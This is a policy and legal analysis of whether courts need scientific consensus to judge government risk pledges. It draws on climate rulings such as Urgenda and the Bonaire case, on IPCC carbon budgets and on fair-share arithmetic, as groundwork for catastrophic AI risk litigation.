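# Do courts need scientific consensus to enforce government pledges on risk? Climate rulings and catastrophic AI risk

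## What must a court have before it can call a government's pledge too weak?

People and organisations have gone to court arguing that governments are doing too little about climate change, and many of their claims rest on human rights or constitutional rights. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead (2025), in the handbook chapter *Human Rights*, put the number of rights-based climate cases at more than a hundred by the end of 2022, most of them against states and public authorities. The best-known of the successful cases is *Urgenda*, in which the Dutch Supreme Court in 2019 ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by 2020. Judges in that case and several others relied on figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

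Governments have since made promises about artificial intelligence too, including some about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or comparable harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. There is no agreed figure for that risk. A lawsuit over a weak AI promise would have little legal basis if courts could correct climate targets only because scientists had settled on figures, but the matter is more open if courts needed less than that. Much therefore depends on what a judge must have before calling a state's effort too small, and most of the law on that point is older than the climate cases.

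### Pledges that states write for themselves

A pledge is a commitment whose content a government sets for itself. The standard example is the "nationally determined contribution", the climate plan each country files under the Paris Agreement, a 2015 treaty.

The earlier Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, had an annex listing binding targets for 37 industrialised states and the European Union. The targets averaged 5 percent below 1990 emissions over 2008 to 2012. A judge could compare a country's reported emissions with its listed target to see whether it had complied.

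The Paris Agreement sets a shared goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but it does not assign any country a numerical target. Under Article 4, every party must prepare a contribution and file a new one every five years. Each contribution is meant to go further than the last and to reflect the country's "highest possible ambition", in the light of its circumstances.

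If a country pledges to cut emissions by 30 percent and cuts them by only 20, a court can compare the result with the pledge. The shortfall does not by itself prove a breach, because the International Court of Justice, in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, read the Paris Agreement as requiring best efforts to reach the pledged target but not a guarantee of success. If another country pledges 10 percent and delivers 10, a claimant who thinks that was too little cannot use the pledge itself to show it. The claimant needs some figure, range or test that does not depend on the judge's own opinion.

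The pledges plainly fall short in total, but this does little to help a court judge any one of them. *The judicial assessment of states' action on climate change mitigation* (Mayer, 2022) cited a United Nations estimate that the contributions then on file were in line with about 2.7°C of warming by 2100, and the parties themselves had recorded their "serious concern" about the gap. The treaty has no formula for dividing the shortfall among countries, so any government can agree that the total is inadequate and maintain that its own pledge is enough.

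The International Court of Justice has limited states' freedom to make weak pledges but has not removed it. The court rejected some states' argument that the content of a contribution was entirely up to them. It held that a party's discretion is limited, that the party must do its utmost, and that all the contributions "when taken together" must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Mayer's 2022 reading of the treaty, that it does not require contributions to match the temperature goal, is now hard to maintain, though an advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment would. But the 1.5°C test applies to the whole set of pledges, and the judges put no figure on any one country's highest possible ambition. For a judge reviewing a single national plan, the most direct comparison in the treaty is between the new pledge and the old one, and a state that started very low can pass that test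 by doing slightly better.

### The duty to protect people from a danger the state knows about

Claimants have therefore looked outside the treaty, most often to human rights. In rights-based risk litigation, they argue that a state violates rights by failing to guard people against a future danger. The argument depends on a positive obligation, a state's duty to take steps to protect a right as well as not violate it. For example, the European Convention on Human Rights requires a state, within limits, to stop others from killing people, in addition to not killing anyone unlawfully itself.

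The European Court of Human Rights gave the classic statement of those limits in *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998). Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He followed and photographed Ahmet and took the boy's surname. Police met with the school about him five times in spring 1987, and over the following months somebody repeatedly attacked the Osmans' home and property. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family argued that the police had ample warning.

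The British government argued that the state should be liable only for gross dereliction or wilful disregard of its duty. The court rejected this test as too rigid. It held that a state breaches its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or persons from a third party's crimes, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid it. The court also held that the duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities, so they don't have to act on every claimed risk to life.

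The family lost on this point by seventeen votes to three. According to the case summary *Osman v. United Kingdom*, they could not identify a decisive stage at which the police knew or should have known that the Osmans' lives were at real and immediate risk. The court gave weight to expert opinion. A psychiatrist had examined Paget-Lewis three times and found no mental illness, and the court thought it unreasonable to expect the police to consider him highly dangerous when the psychiatrist had not. But the judges never asked for a probability. A court decides from the evidence whether a risk is "real" and "immediate", without an agreed percentage as the threshold.

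Stoyanova notes in *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* that the European court has consistently tied positive obligations to what the authorities knew or ought to have known. The rest of the *Osman* formula assumes an identifiable victim and an immediate threat, so it fits a slow danger to millions of people less well. The court nonetheless recognised positive obligations to limit climate change in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. The academic blog Strasbourg Observers (2024) called this step probably the most impactful and controversial in the judgment.

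Once a duty exists, a court has to judge whether the state has met it, usually by the standard of due diligence, which is the care a state must take to prevent harm. A state that did everything it should have done is not at fault if the harm happens anyway, and a careless state fails the standard even if no harm follows. International courts often speak of "all the means at its disposal", but Mayer is surely right that nobody can take the phrase literally, because a state that spent everything on one danger would have nothing left for the others. The standard is therefore reasonable care. The International Court of Justice treats it as a sliding scale, on which a state must do more the more probable and serious the harm is, and the wealthier the state is. States must also seek out the scientific information they need, and under the precautionary principle they may not put off action merely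 because the science is uncertain.

The European court also allows a margin of appreciation, which is the room for choice it leaves to national authorities. The margin can be narrow on one aspect of a problem and wide on another. Eckes (2025), in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, reads *KlimaSeniorinnen* as having reduced the margin for a state's climate objectives. For remedies, the court left Switzerland to work out the specific measures itself, with help from the Committee of Ministers, which supervises how states carry out judgments.

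Under these doctrines, a judge must ask whether the state did enough. None of them sets a quantity that counts as enough, so the judge has to get it from another source.

### Judges who may decline and judges who may not

In the United States, a court can dismiss a case without deciding its merits if there is no standard for resolving it. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), a dispute over electoral districts in Tennessee, the U.S. Supreme Court listed six features, any one of which may mark a "political question" that courts should leave to the elected branches. One is "a lack of judicially discoverable and manageable standards for resolving it". A judicially manageable standard is a rule definite enough for a court to apply without making policy itself. A related feature is that the court could not decide the case without first settling a policy matter that is clearly not for judges.

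The justices sided with the Tennessee voters, finding that none of the six features was present, and sent the case back for trial. The opinion also gives an example of how a standard can allow a court to rule on a subject. Judges normally let the government decide when a war or an emergency has ended, but where clear criteria are available, a court may ask whether the emergency behind a law, such as wartime rent control, still exists.

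A later districting case, *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), went the other way. Voters in North Carolina and Maryland complained that the party in power had drawn congressional districts to its own advantage, and they won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court threw out those rulings because it saw no manageable standard for deciding such claims. It reasoned that some partisanship in drawing districts is a normal part of politics, so a judge would have to say how much is too much. Governments also normally accept some risk, so an American court hearing that one has accepted too much faces much the same difficulty. A federal appeals court dismissed *Juliana*, a climate suit by young Americans, partly out of concern for the separation of powers.

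Many other legal systems do not let a judge stop there. Under Article 4 of the French *Code civil*, a judge who refuses to decide because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Dutch law has a similar ban. The Swiss and Italian codes direct the judge to other sources when no written rule applies. Louisiana's code does too, so the contrast with the United States is not complete. Common-law judges outside the United States routinely decide new kinds of cases. Mayer found no international court that had refused to decide a dispute between parties because the law was unclear.

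This difference matters less for the result than one might expect. A court that must decide a case can still rule against the claimant, and a judge with no standard to apply can simply hold that the state acted within its discretion. Maxwell, Mead and van Berkel, in *Legal standards for judging States' mitigation efforts*, report a similar pattern, in which many courts have accepted that states have a legal duty to cut emissions, but fewer have gone on to judge whether a state's overall effort was sufficient. Some found the state's discretion so wide that no breach was possible. The lack of a standard can thus lead to a dismissal in Washington and a ruling in Berlin that the state acted within its discretion. The Berlin ruling is more useful to the next claimant, because it puts the duty on record and leaves only the standard to be established.

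### Three uses of science, and a dam

Eckes, Nedevska and Setzer, in *Separation of Powers*, identify four stages of a climate case at which judges worry about overstepping their role: whether the court may hear the case, whether a duty exists, whether the state has breached it, and what the state must now do. Science can help at each stage after the first. It can show that the risk is real, which supports the duty. It can set the minimum a state must do, which lets a court find a breach. It can also supply the wording of an order that the state can follow. Discussions of "the science" in court often fail to separate these three uses, and an invented case makes them easier to distinguish.

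A ministry runs an old dam above a town. It has pledged to keep the reservoir at a safe level, which it has decided is 50 metres. Cracks have appeared in the dam wall. Residents sue, claiming a violation of their right to life, and both sides call engineers as witnesses.

**Showing that the risk is real.** All the engineers agree that the wall could fail in a heavy flood, but they disagree widely about the odds. One team puts the chance at 1 in 100 each year and another at 1 in 2,000, which over fifty years comes to about 40 percent and 2.5 percent. The court may not need to choose between them, because there is a town below the wall and a careful owner would act on even the lower figure. (Whether so slow a danger counts as "immediate" is a separate legal argument.) The case would be different if half of the engineers thought the cracks were cosmetic, because the ministry could then answer,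 much as the British government did in *Osman*, that a competent professional had looked and seen no threat.

Suppose the engineers' recommended maximum levels range from 35 to 45 metres. The engineers do not agree on a figure, but the ministry's 50 metres is above all their recommendations, so the court can call the pledge too weak without taking sides. If the recommendations instead range from 40 to 55 metres, the ministry's figure falls within that range. To call the pledge too weak, the court would then have to prefer some engineers to others, or decide for itself how much danger the town should bear so that farmers downstream can have water. Engineers can estimate the chance of failure at each level, but they have no special authority on which chance is acceptable.

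A judge may also find a minimum that involves no disputed number, for example by asking whether the ministry inspected the wall or whether the 50-metre limit contradicts the ministry's own safety manual. Several of the standards that Maxwell and colleagues propose for climate plans are of this type. Courts would check, for instance, whether a plan's short-term measures fit its long-term goal, and whether it is detailed enough to show how the cuts will happen. Such checks catch a careless or incoherent plan, but they are much less effective against a careful, coherent plan whose cuts are too small.

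**Wording an order.** An order to "make the dam safe" is useless because the ministry believes it already has. Anyone with a gauge can check whether the ministry has obeyed an order to lower the water to 45 metres by 1 June. If engineers' recommendations run from 35 to 45 metres, that order also requires no more than the least cautious engineer would. A court without a usable range could declare the present limit unlawful and leave the replacement to the ministry, or order an independent assessment within six months and a new limit based on the findings. Wewerinke-Singh and Mead list a similar variety of remedies in climate cases, from declarations alone to orders imposing a particular emissions target. Eckes and colleagues describe courts that found a breach of a substantive duty but ordered the government only to follow a procedure.

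The residents might therefore have experts who all agree on the danger but differ widely on the safe level, and get an order that mentions no level. "Scientific consensus" could mean agreement that a danger exists, agreement on its size, or agreement on what would be enough to meet it, and a court might need one of these without the others. So we need to ask, first about the climate rulings and then about catastrophic AI risk, which of a court's three tasks require scientific consensus, if any: finding that a risk is real, setting the minimum a state must do, and wording an order.

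## How does climate science get from a temperature limit to a figure for one country?

Climate scientists cannot recommend a national emissions target directly from the evidence, as the engineers in the dam example could with a water level, because warming depends on all countries' combined emissions. To get from a 1.5°C limit to a percentage cut in one country's emissions by a given year, somebody has to estimate how much carbon dioxide (CO2) the world can still emit, spread that amount over time, and divide it among countries. Some of these steps are measurement, some are modelling, and some are value judgements.

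The temperature limit is a value judgment, like the acceptable chance of failure for the dam. Governments set it, rather loosely, in the Paris Agreement.

### How the IPCC arrives at an agreed text

The IPCC recruits scientists to assess published research and does none of its own. IPCC (2013) sets out the procedures. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau picks each chapter's authors, aiming for a spread of scientific views, regions and experience. Experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second. Authors must describe competing views that have significant scientific support, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

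The assessment process is large. The volume on impacts and adaptation alone, one of three main volumes of the Sixth Assessment Report, had 231 lead authors, 675 contributing authors and 62,418 review comments, according to *Request for an Advisory Opinion from the International Court of Justice* (2024) by the environmental law group ClientEarth.

Authors assign their findings a level of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how far the studies agree. Where they can estimate the probability of a result, they use fixed terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" (0 to 1 percent) to "virtually certain" (99 to 100 percent). A judge can therefore see how far the authors trust each finding.

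At the end, government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers, a short digest of the report, line by line. The scientists take part to keep the wording consistent with the chapters. The IPCC (2024) says government endorsement underpins a report's authority. That endorsement also matters in court, because a government that agreed to a sentence will struggle to argue later that it is bad science. The procedures let the Panel note substantial disagreements, so a state that kept quiet had a way to object.

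Government delegates approve only the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. They "accept" the chapters as a balanced account without discussing each line, and the cover of a report accepted this way must state that it is "not approved in detail". A figure in a summary therefore has firmer government backing than one from a chapter, such as the 25 to 40 percent range. ClientEarth told the International Court of Justice that, after this process, there can be no doubt that states agree with the IPCC's findings, but that claim is too strong for most of the reports' text.

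Approval also lets governments shape the text. A scholarly chapter, *politics of approval*, traces their influence from the outline and the nomination of authors to the approval session, their last chance to tone a finding down or play it up. It is hard for any government to disown a sentence in court once hostile delegates have accepted it, but the same bargaining may have removed or softened other sentences.

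The IPCC establishes what measurements and models jointly support, without doing the measuring or modelling itself. Governments then check the wording of the summary.

### From a temperature limit to a carbon budget

Carbon budgets are possible because warming from CO2 rises almost linearly with the total amount people have ever emitted, a finding the IPCC reaffirmed in 2021 with high confidence. Each further tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but oceans and land also absorb a smaller fraction of later emissions, and the effects roughly cancel. Every 1,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of CO2 adds about 0.45°C. It makes little difference whether people emit it this decade or next, so each temperature limit corresponds to a total amount of CO2.

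The Sixth Assessment Report gave the remaining budgets from the start of 2020. The budget for staying under 1.5°C was 400 gigatonnes for a 67 percent chance and 500 for a 50 percent chance. For 2°C, the budgets at the same probabilities were 1,150 and 1,350 gigatonnes.

The authors used a formula that looks like this, with single letters in place of their abbreviations:

B = (L − H − N − Z) ÷ R − F

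The term in brackets is the warming that future CO2 emissions can cause without exceeding the limit, and dividing it by R converts degrees into tonnes. A large group of climate scientists updates the inputs every year using the IPCC's methods. The values below come from the latest update, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for an even chance of 1.5°C | What kind of input it is |
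|---|---|---|---|
| B | CO2 budget, counted from the middle of 2016–2025 | about 350 gigatonnes | Result |
| L | Temperature limit | 1.5°C | Choice of values |
| H | Human-caused warming so far (2016–2025 average, compared with 1850–1900) | 1.24°C | Measurement, plus modelling to separate human from natural causes |
| N | Future warming from everything except CO2, such as methane and changes in air pollution | 0.10°C | Modelling, with assumptions about policy |
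| Z | Warming still to come from past CO2 once emissions stop | 0°C | Modelling |
| R | Warming per 1,000 gigatonnes of CO2 | 0.45°C | Measurement and modelling |
| F | CO2 equivalent of feedbacks that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost | 7 gigatonnes | Modelling |

The bracket comes to 0.16°C. Dividing by 0.45 and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 356 gigatonnes, and subtracting F leaves about 349. The world had emitted 213 gigatonnes of that by the end of 2025, which leaves about 136. This result, calculated from rounded inputs, is close to the 130 gigatonnes that Forster and colleagues publish for the period from the start of 2026.

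The chosen probability determines which value of R to use. The IPCC's likely range for R is 0.27 to 0.63°C. An 83 percent chance of staying under the limit requires planning for the top of that range, and the same calculation with 0.63 leaves only about 34 gigatonnes (the published figure is 30). Choosing between 50, 67 and 83 percent means deciding how much risk to run. This is a second choice of values, and it is easy to overlook because it appears in a column heading.

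These percentages cover only the uncertainty in R, so the budget is less certain than they suggest. It could be about 200 gigatonnes higher or lower depending on how far countries cut gases other than CO2, which is more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5°C. The published figure assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, which is partly up to the governments whose pledges a court might be reviewing. The budget also depends on which feedbacks a model includes. *Permafrost Thaw and Wildfires Continue to Decrease the Remaining Carbon Budget* (2026), from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative, summarises a study in which thawing permafrost and wildfires cut the 1.5°C budget by 25 percent and the 2°C budget by 17 percent, compared with models that leave them out.

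### A budget that moves every year

The newest published carbon budget for 1.5°C is 150 gigatonnes of CO2, counted from the start of 2027. The Global Carbon Project, a research network, released it in November in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The project expects total CO2 emissions of 43.3 gigatonnes in 2026, and at that rate the budget would last about three and a half years.

This later figure is larger than the 130 gigatonnes of Forster and colleagues, even though theirs starts a year earlier. The groups work separately and use somewhat different inputs. For January 2026, the date that Forster and colleagues used, the Global Carbon Project had estimated 170 gigatonnes. Its budget then fell by only 20 gigatonnes in a year in which the world emitted more than twice that. The other series likewise stood at 130 gigatonnes both before and after 2025. Climate Change Tracker's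 *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that the world emitted about 42 gigatonnes in 2025, but scientists also found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the loss.

One should expect such jumps so close to the limit. With R at 0.45°C, changing the estimate of past warming by 0.01°C moves the budget by about 22 gigatonnes, or half a year of emissions. Estimates of past emissions also change. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), this year's edition put past fossil emissions about 0.3 gigatonnes a year higher than the last one did, mainly because researchers now think cement reabsorbs less CO2.

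Estimates of the 2°C budget vary much less than estimates of the 1.5°C budget, although both rest on the same physics and nearly the same data. For January 2026, Forster and colleagues estimated that 1,050 gigatonnes of CO2 remained for an even chance of staying below 2°C, and the Global Carbon Project estimated 1,055. However, the Paris goal is stricter than an even chance of staying below 2°C.

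The 1.5°C budget also shrinks for reasons other than emissions. The budget for an even chance of staying within the limit fell from 500 gigatonnes at the start of 2020 to 130 at the start of 2026. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 of the lost 370 gigatonnes to emissions in between. Most of the rest came from revised models, mainly of how much the planet will warm as air pollution that now cools it clears. Some came from a higher estimate of past warming.

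A litigant can therefore choose between an older figure that governments approved and a newer one without that approval. Delegates went line by line through the 2021 summary that contains the 400 and 1,350 gigatonne figures. The annual updates use the IPCC's methods but have the backing only of the scientists who wrote them. The next full assessment may not settle this soon. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that governments were still deadlocked over its timetable in November 2025. Many wanted the main reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to read them.

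The 1.5°C budget is nearly gone. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reported in October that the UN Environment Programme now considers a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". Once warming is set to pass a limit, the budget for that limit turns negative. It then measures how much CO2 people would have to remove from the air to return to the limit. This calculation assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting one warmed it, though some model studies suggest that this holds less well for large overshoots.

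### Where the percentages come from

A carbon budget is a total, but governments pledge to cut emissions by a percentage by a certain date. The percentages most often cited in court and in negotiations appear in two IPCC reports but have different origins.

The more recent figure is a global cut of 43 percent in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030, compared with 2019. Research groups use computer models of the world's energy system and economy to find low-cost ways of keeping to a temperature limit. The IPCC's 2022 report on mitigation gathered 97 such pathways that had a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C with at most a slight overshoot. The median cut was 43 percent, and most of the pathways lay between 34 and 60 percent. These results depend on assumptions about the cost of technology and the future removal of CO2 from the air. Government delegates approved the 43 percent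 figure in the report's summary, then included it in UN climate decisions at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022 and Dubai in 2023. In Dubai they added a figure of 60 percent by 2035.

The 43 percent cut is for the world as a whole. Most of the models minimize global cost and include no explicit assumption about fairness. Applying the same percentage to every country is not neutral, because each would keep its present share of world emissions, and a country that emits a lot per person today might still do so in 2030.

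The older range, 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, did apply to particular countries, the industrialised ones listed in the 1992 UN climate treaty. It comes from a box in the IPCC's 2007 mitigation report that compared studies. Each study started from a limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases and divided the necessary cuts between rich and poor countries. The studies used various rules, such as letting emissions per person converge over time or bringing countries in at successive stages of development. The width of the range therefore reflects disagreement about fairness as well as differences between models. In the studies, many developing countries also had to emit substantially less than they otherwise would.

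The range was for the strictest of the box's three concentration levels, 450 parts per million of CO2 equivalent, which very roughly corresponds to an even chance of staying under 2°C. For 550 parts per million, which would lead to more warming, the range was 10 to 30 percent. The two ranges overlap, so a 25 percent cut fits either level. Which level a reader uses as the standard depends on the temperature limit they have already chosen.

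Delegates never approved the 25 to 40 percent range line by line, because it was not in the Summary for Policymakers. Governments backed it later, first at Bali in 2007, where a footnote to their decision cited the relevant pages, and then at Cancún in 2010, where the parties to the Kyoto Protocol cited the range itself for developed countries "as a group". The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* later applied it to the Netherlands alone. Neither the 2007 report nor the UN decisions provided a way to derive a single country's figure from the range for the group.

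### Dividing the total among countries

Physics does not determine whose emissions should fall fastest. A country's fair share is the part of the global effort that falls to it under a chosen principle of equity, and whoever calculates it has to pick from several rules. IPCC summaries must be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", and the organisation does not pick a rule. The UN climate treaties refer to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", but do not specify how much weight to give each.

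Suppose a country has 1 percent of the world's people and emits 2 percent of the world's CO2, or about 0.84 gigatonnes a year. Its income per person is twice the world average. The table counts from January 2020 and uses the Sixth Assessment Report's budgets. "Years left" means the time until the budget runs out if emissions stay constant.

| Principle | Share of a 400-gigatonne budget (67 percent chance of 1.5°C) | Years left | Share of a 1,350-gigatonne budget (even chance of 2°C) | Years left |
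|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current emissions | 8 Gt | 9.5 | 27 Gt | 32 |
| Equal shares per person | 4 Gt | 4.8 | 13.5 Gt | 16 |
| Capacity to pay | 2 Gt | 2.4 | 6.75 Gt | 8 |
| Historical responsibility since 1990 | −6 Gt | none | 3.5 Gt | 4.2 |

Sharing the budget by current emissions gives the country 2 percent of it, because the country now produces 2 percent of emissions. Critics call this "grandfathering" and object that it rewards countries for having polluted. Defenders point out that no country can replace its power stations and cars overnight. Sharing the budget equally per person would give the country half as much.

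The row on capacity uses a crude rule, under which people twice as rich as average get half the average allowance. The thinking is that a rich country can cut emissions faster without much hardship, and that poor countries need more of the remaining allowance. A full version of the rule would also have to rescale the shares so that they add up to the world total.

Historical responsibility takes the most arithmetic. The world emitted about 1,000 gigatonnes between 1990 and 2019. Adding the 400 still available gives 1,400, and the country's people were entitled to 1 percent of that, or 14 gigatonnes. If the country produced 2 percent of emissions throughout, it had already used 20 and starts 2020 with a debt of 6. The starting date makes a large difference. Advocates of 1990 argue that governments could hardly claim ignorance after the IPCC published its first report that year. If the count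 starts in 1850, the world total to 2019 is about 2,400 gigatonnes, the country's debt under the 1.5°C budget grows to 20, and it has exceeded its share of even the 2°C budget by more than 10. In practice, a negative budget means cutting at home and also paying for cuts elsewhere or removing CO2 from the air, not ending all emissions at once.

With the newest budget of 150 gigatonnes from 2027, a share based on current emissions would give the country 3 gigatonnes, enough for about three and a half years. Equal shares would give it 1.5 gigatonnes, enough for under two years. Under historical responsibility since 1990, its debt would have grown to about 11 gigatonnes.

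Even a figure such as 2 percent for a country's share of global emissions depends on an accounting convention. The rules for reporting to the UN let governments count forest growth on managed land as a removal, including growth that happens only because there is more CO2 in the air. Scientists usually treat that growth as part of the natural carbon sink. Forster and colleagues found that national inventories of all greenhouse gases for 2023 added up to 10.6 gigatonnes of CO2 equivalent less than the estimate made with the IPCC's method, with most of the gap coming from forests and other land. A court that compares a heavily forested country's reported emissions with a scientific carbon budget may therefore be comparing figures that count forest growth differently.

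Turning a budget into a target for 2030 requires one more assumption, about the path emissions take. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, the budget lasts twice as long as it would if they stayed constant. With 27 gigatonnes, the invented country would reach zero after about 64 years, so by 2030 its emissions would have to be about 16 percent below their 2019 level. The required cut would be about 31 percent with 13.5 gigatonnes and about 52 percent with 8 gigatonnes. With 4 gigatonnes, the country would have to reach zero before 2030.

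These figures are all based on the same climate science. They differ because they assume different temperature limits, different chances of exceeding the limit and different rules for sharing emissions among countries. Changing the sharing rule alone can reduce the figure from 27 gigatonnes to 3.5. A pledge to cut by 10 percent would fall short of every figure in the table. Similarly, in one version of the dam case, the ministry's 50 metres exceeded what every engineer advised. A pledge to cut by 40 percent would be enough under some assumptions and too little under others, so a court could not call it inadequate without choosing among them or showing that the government had already chosen.

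## What did IPCC percentage ranges do in the Dutch and Belgian rulings?

Judges in the Netherlands and Belgium have ruled three times that a government's climate effort was too weak. Each time, they faced the difficulty that any figure for a single country depends on contested choices about temperature, probability and fairness. They mostly avoided making those choices by looking for a number so low that the government had no good argument for going below it.

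### Urgenda and the lower end of 25 to 40 percent

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental foundation, and some 900 citizens sued the state. The District Court in The Hague ruled in Urgenda's favour in 2015, relying on the duty of care in Dutch tort law. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2018, as did the Supreme Court in 2019, but both relied on the European Convention on Human Rights instead. All three courts required emissions in 2020 to be at least 25 percent below their 1990 level.

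The Dutch state accepted that human emissions were warming the planet and that the consequences could be very dangerous. The IPCC's general findings supplied the remaining evidence that the risk was real, so the 25 to 40 percent range did little to establish it. The parties disagreed about how much the Netherlands had to cut emissions by 2020. When the district court heard the case, the government expected a cut of 17 percent at most.

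Under the 1992 UN climate treaty, the Netherlands had promised, as a developed country, to "take the lead" in cutting emissions, but treaty law did not say by how much. As Maxwell and colleagues describe it, the Supreme Court used the IPCC range to work out what that promise meant in practice. The court followed its independent legal advisers, who called the range a "reasoned proposal" that could serve as a starting point for defining the state's duty, because it came from scientific studies and covered a broad spectrum of methods for dividing the effort. They did not think it bound the court or gave "cut and dried answers" about a fair share.

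This modest description helps explain why the courts used the lower end of the range. A judge who chose 25 percent could point out that the government's plans fell below the whole range, while choosing 33 percent would have required a reason to prefer some sharing rules to others.

The courts also gave a lot of weight to the UN decisions, from Bali and Cancún onwards, in which governments had endorsed the range. The Netherlands took part in those decisions. Although they do not bind states as a treaty does, the Supreme Court treated them as evidence of broad agreement among governments, which judges may use when they interpret the Convention.

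The Dutch government's earlier positions also weakened its defence. Until about 2011 it had aimed for a 30 percent cut by 2020, and in 2009 it told parliament that developed countries needed to cut by 25 to 40 percent to stay on a credible path to the 2°C goal. It then switched to the European Union's joint target of 20 percent without giving a scientific reason why a smaller cut was now enough. In court it argued that it could catch up after 2020. The judges answered that delay raises total emissions and requires steeper cuts later, and that the state had not shown how its slower route would still meet the goal. The old target helped put the burden of explanation on the state, but the courts did not enforce that target and instead ordered a cut of 25 percent.

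Urgenda had asked for a cut of as much as 40 percent. The district judges went no higher than 25 percent because they thought the state was entitled to some discretion. Their order stated that figure, so anyone could check compliance against the national emissions inventory. The final figures for 2020 showed a cut of just over 25 percent, partly because of the pandemic.

The courts therefore used the range to set the minimum and to word the order. The weakest step, which Mayer has criticised, was applying a range for developed countries as a group to one member. The Supreme Court answered largely by expecting the state to justify doing less than the group. Dutch emissions per person were high, and the state had given no convincing reason. That is a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but it does not make 25 percent a scientific finding about the Netherlands.

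### Klimaatzaak: a European target applied to Belgium

The Belgian association Klimaatzaak ("climate case") sued the federal state and the three regions. In November 2023 the Brussels Court of Appeal found that the federal state, Flanders and the Brussels region, but not Wallonia, had violated human rights and their duty of care. It ordered those three authorities to do their part in cutting Belgium's emissions to at least 55 percent below 1990 levels by 2030.

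The old IPCC range covered only the period to 2020, so it could help the court judge Belgium's past record but could not supply a target for 2030. The European Union had meanwhile written a 55 percent cut into its Climate Law as a joint target for all its members. The Brussels judges considered that figure in light of climate science and treated it as the least Belgium could do. The claimants had wanted a deeper cut, but the court declined to order one, to leave the authorities their political discretion.

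As in *Urgenda*, the judges took a figure for a group of countries and applied it to one member. But this figure came from legislation, and the judges used the science mainly to show that it was not too demanding. This probably makes the figure harder for Belgium to attack as unscientific, but it also invites the objection that the EU divides its joint target among members by separate rules and never required 55 percent of each.

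The court put off a decision on penalty payments until it had official emission figures for 2022 to 2024. The Flemish government said it would take the case to the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court, which reviews only points of law.

### Bonaire: a world average as a national minimum

Bonaire is a low-lying Caribbean island of about 26,000 people that became part of the country of the Netherlands in 2010. Greenpeace Netherlands sued the State on the islanders' behalf and won much of its case on 28 January 2026. Under the judgment, The Hague District Court's *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2026:1347* (2026), a court may order the State to act only if there is a serious violation of human rights, or the threat of one, and it is clear enough what would avert the danger and "what can at least be expected of the State".

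The parties hardly disagreed about the danger. Scenarios from the Dutch meteorological institute put sea-level rise around Bonaire by 2100 at 31 to 127 centimetres, or up to 3.4 metres if processes such as destabilisation of the Antarctic ice sheet set in. The state stressed that the speed and extent of the effects were uncertain, but accepted that the island was already suffering and would suffer more. The judges did not choose among the scenarios. Following the European Court of Human Rights in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, they presumed a causal link between a state's failure to tackle climate change and the known types of harm, and left it to the state to disprove the link. They rejected the claim under the right to life because Greenpeace had not shown an acute threat to the islanders' lives, and the case went ahead under Article 8, which protects private and family life.

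The Hague District Court concluded that developed countries must cut their own emissions by at least 43 percent between 2019 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. It called these figures a "lower limit". Governments had recognised at Sharm el-Sheikh in 2022 that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a 43 percent cut in global greenhouse gas emissions over the same period. The court also relied on developed countries' agreement to take the lead and on the first "global stocktake", a UN review of progress, which found that countries were behind.

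The conference text does not say this. It gives a figure for the world, and its next paragraph refers to equity and to countries' different responsibilities and capabilities. Governments "recognised" what the temperature goal requires, which is weaker than promising to do it at home. The court's inference is still fairly natural, because if rich countries cut by less than the world average, poorer countries must cut by more, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to lead. Maxwell and colleagues had suggested much the same fallback for judges who did not want to work through the literature on fair shares, proposing that a developed country should at least cut faster than the global average.

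However, applying the world's percentage to a single country is a form of grandfathering. The judges faulted the state for not explaining why Dutch emissions per person, well above the global average, were equitable, but their own 43 percent starts from those same emissions. It makes sense as a lower limit but would be a poor measure of the Dutch fair share.

### Is the Dutch target below 43 percent?

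The Dutch Climate Act says ministers shall "strive" for a 55 percent cut by 2030, measured from 1990. The court faulted this target because it was not binding and used a different base year and different emission sources from the UN figure. It found a "strong indication" that both the Dutch and the European targets were below the UN minimum, and held that the state's arguments had not ruled this out. In its judgment, the court did not convert the figures to a common base year.

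If 1990 emissions are set at 100, a 55 percent cut leaves 45. A 43 percent cut from 2019 leaves 57 percent of 2019 emissions. The two targets are equal if 2019 emissions were 45 ÷ 0.57, or about 79, a fall of about 21 percent since 1990. If emissions fell by less than that, the Dutch formula is stricter.

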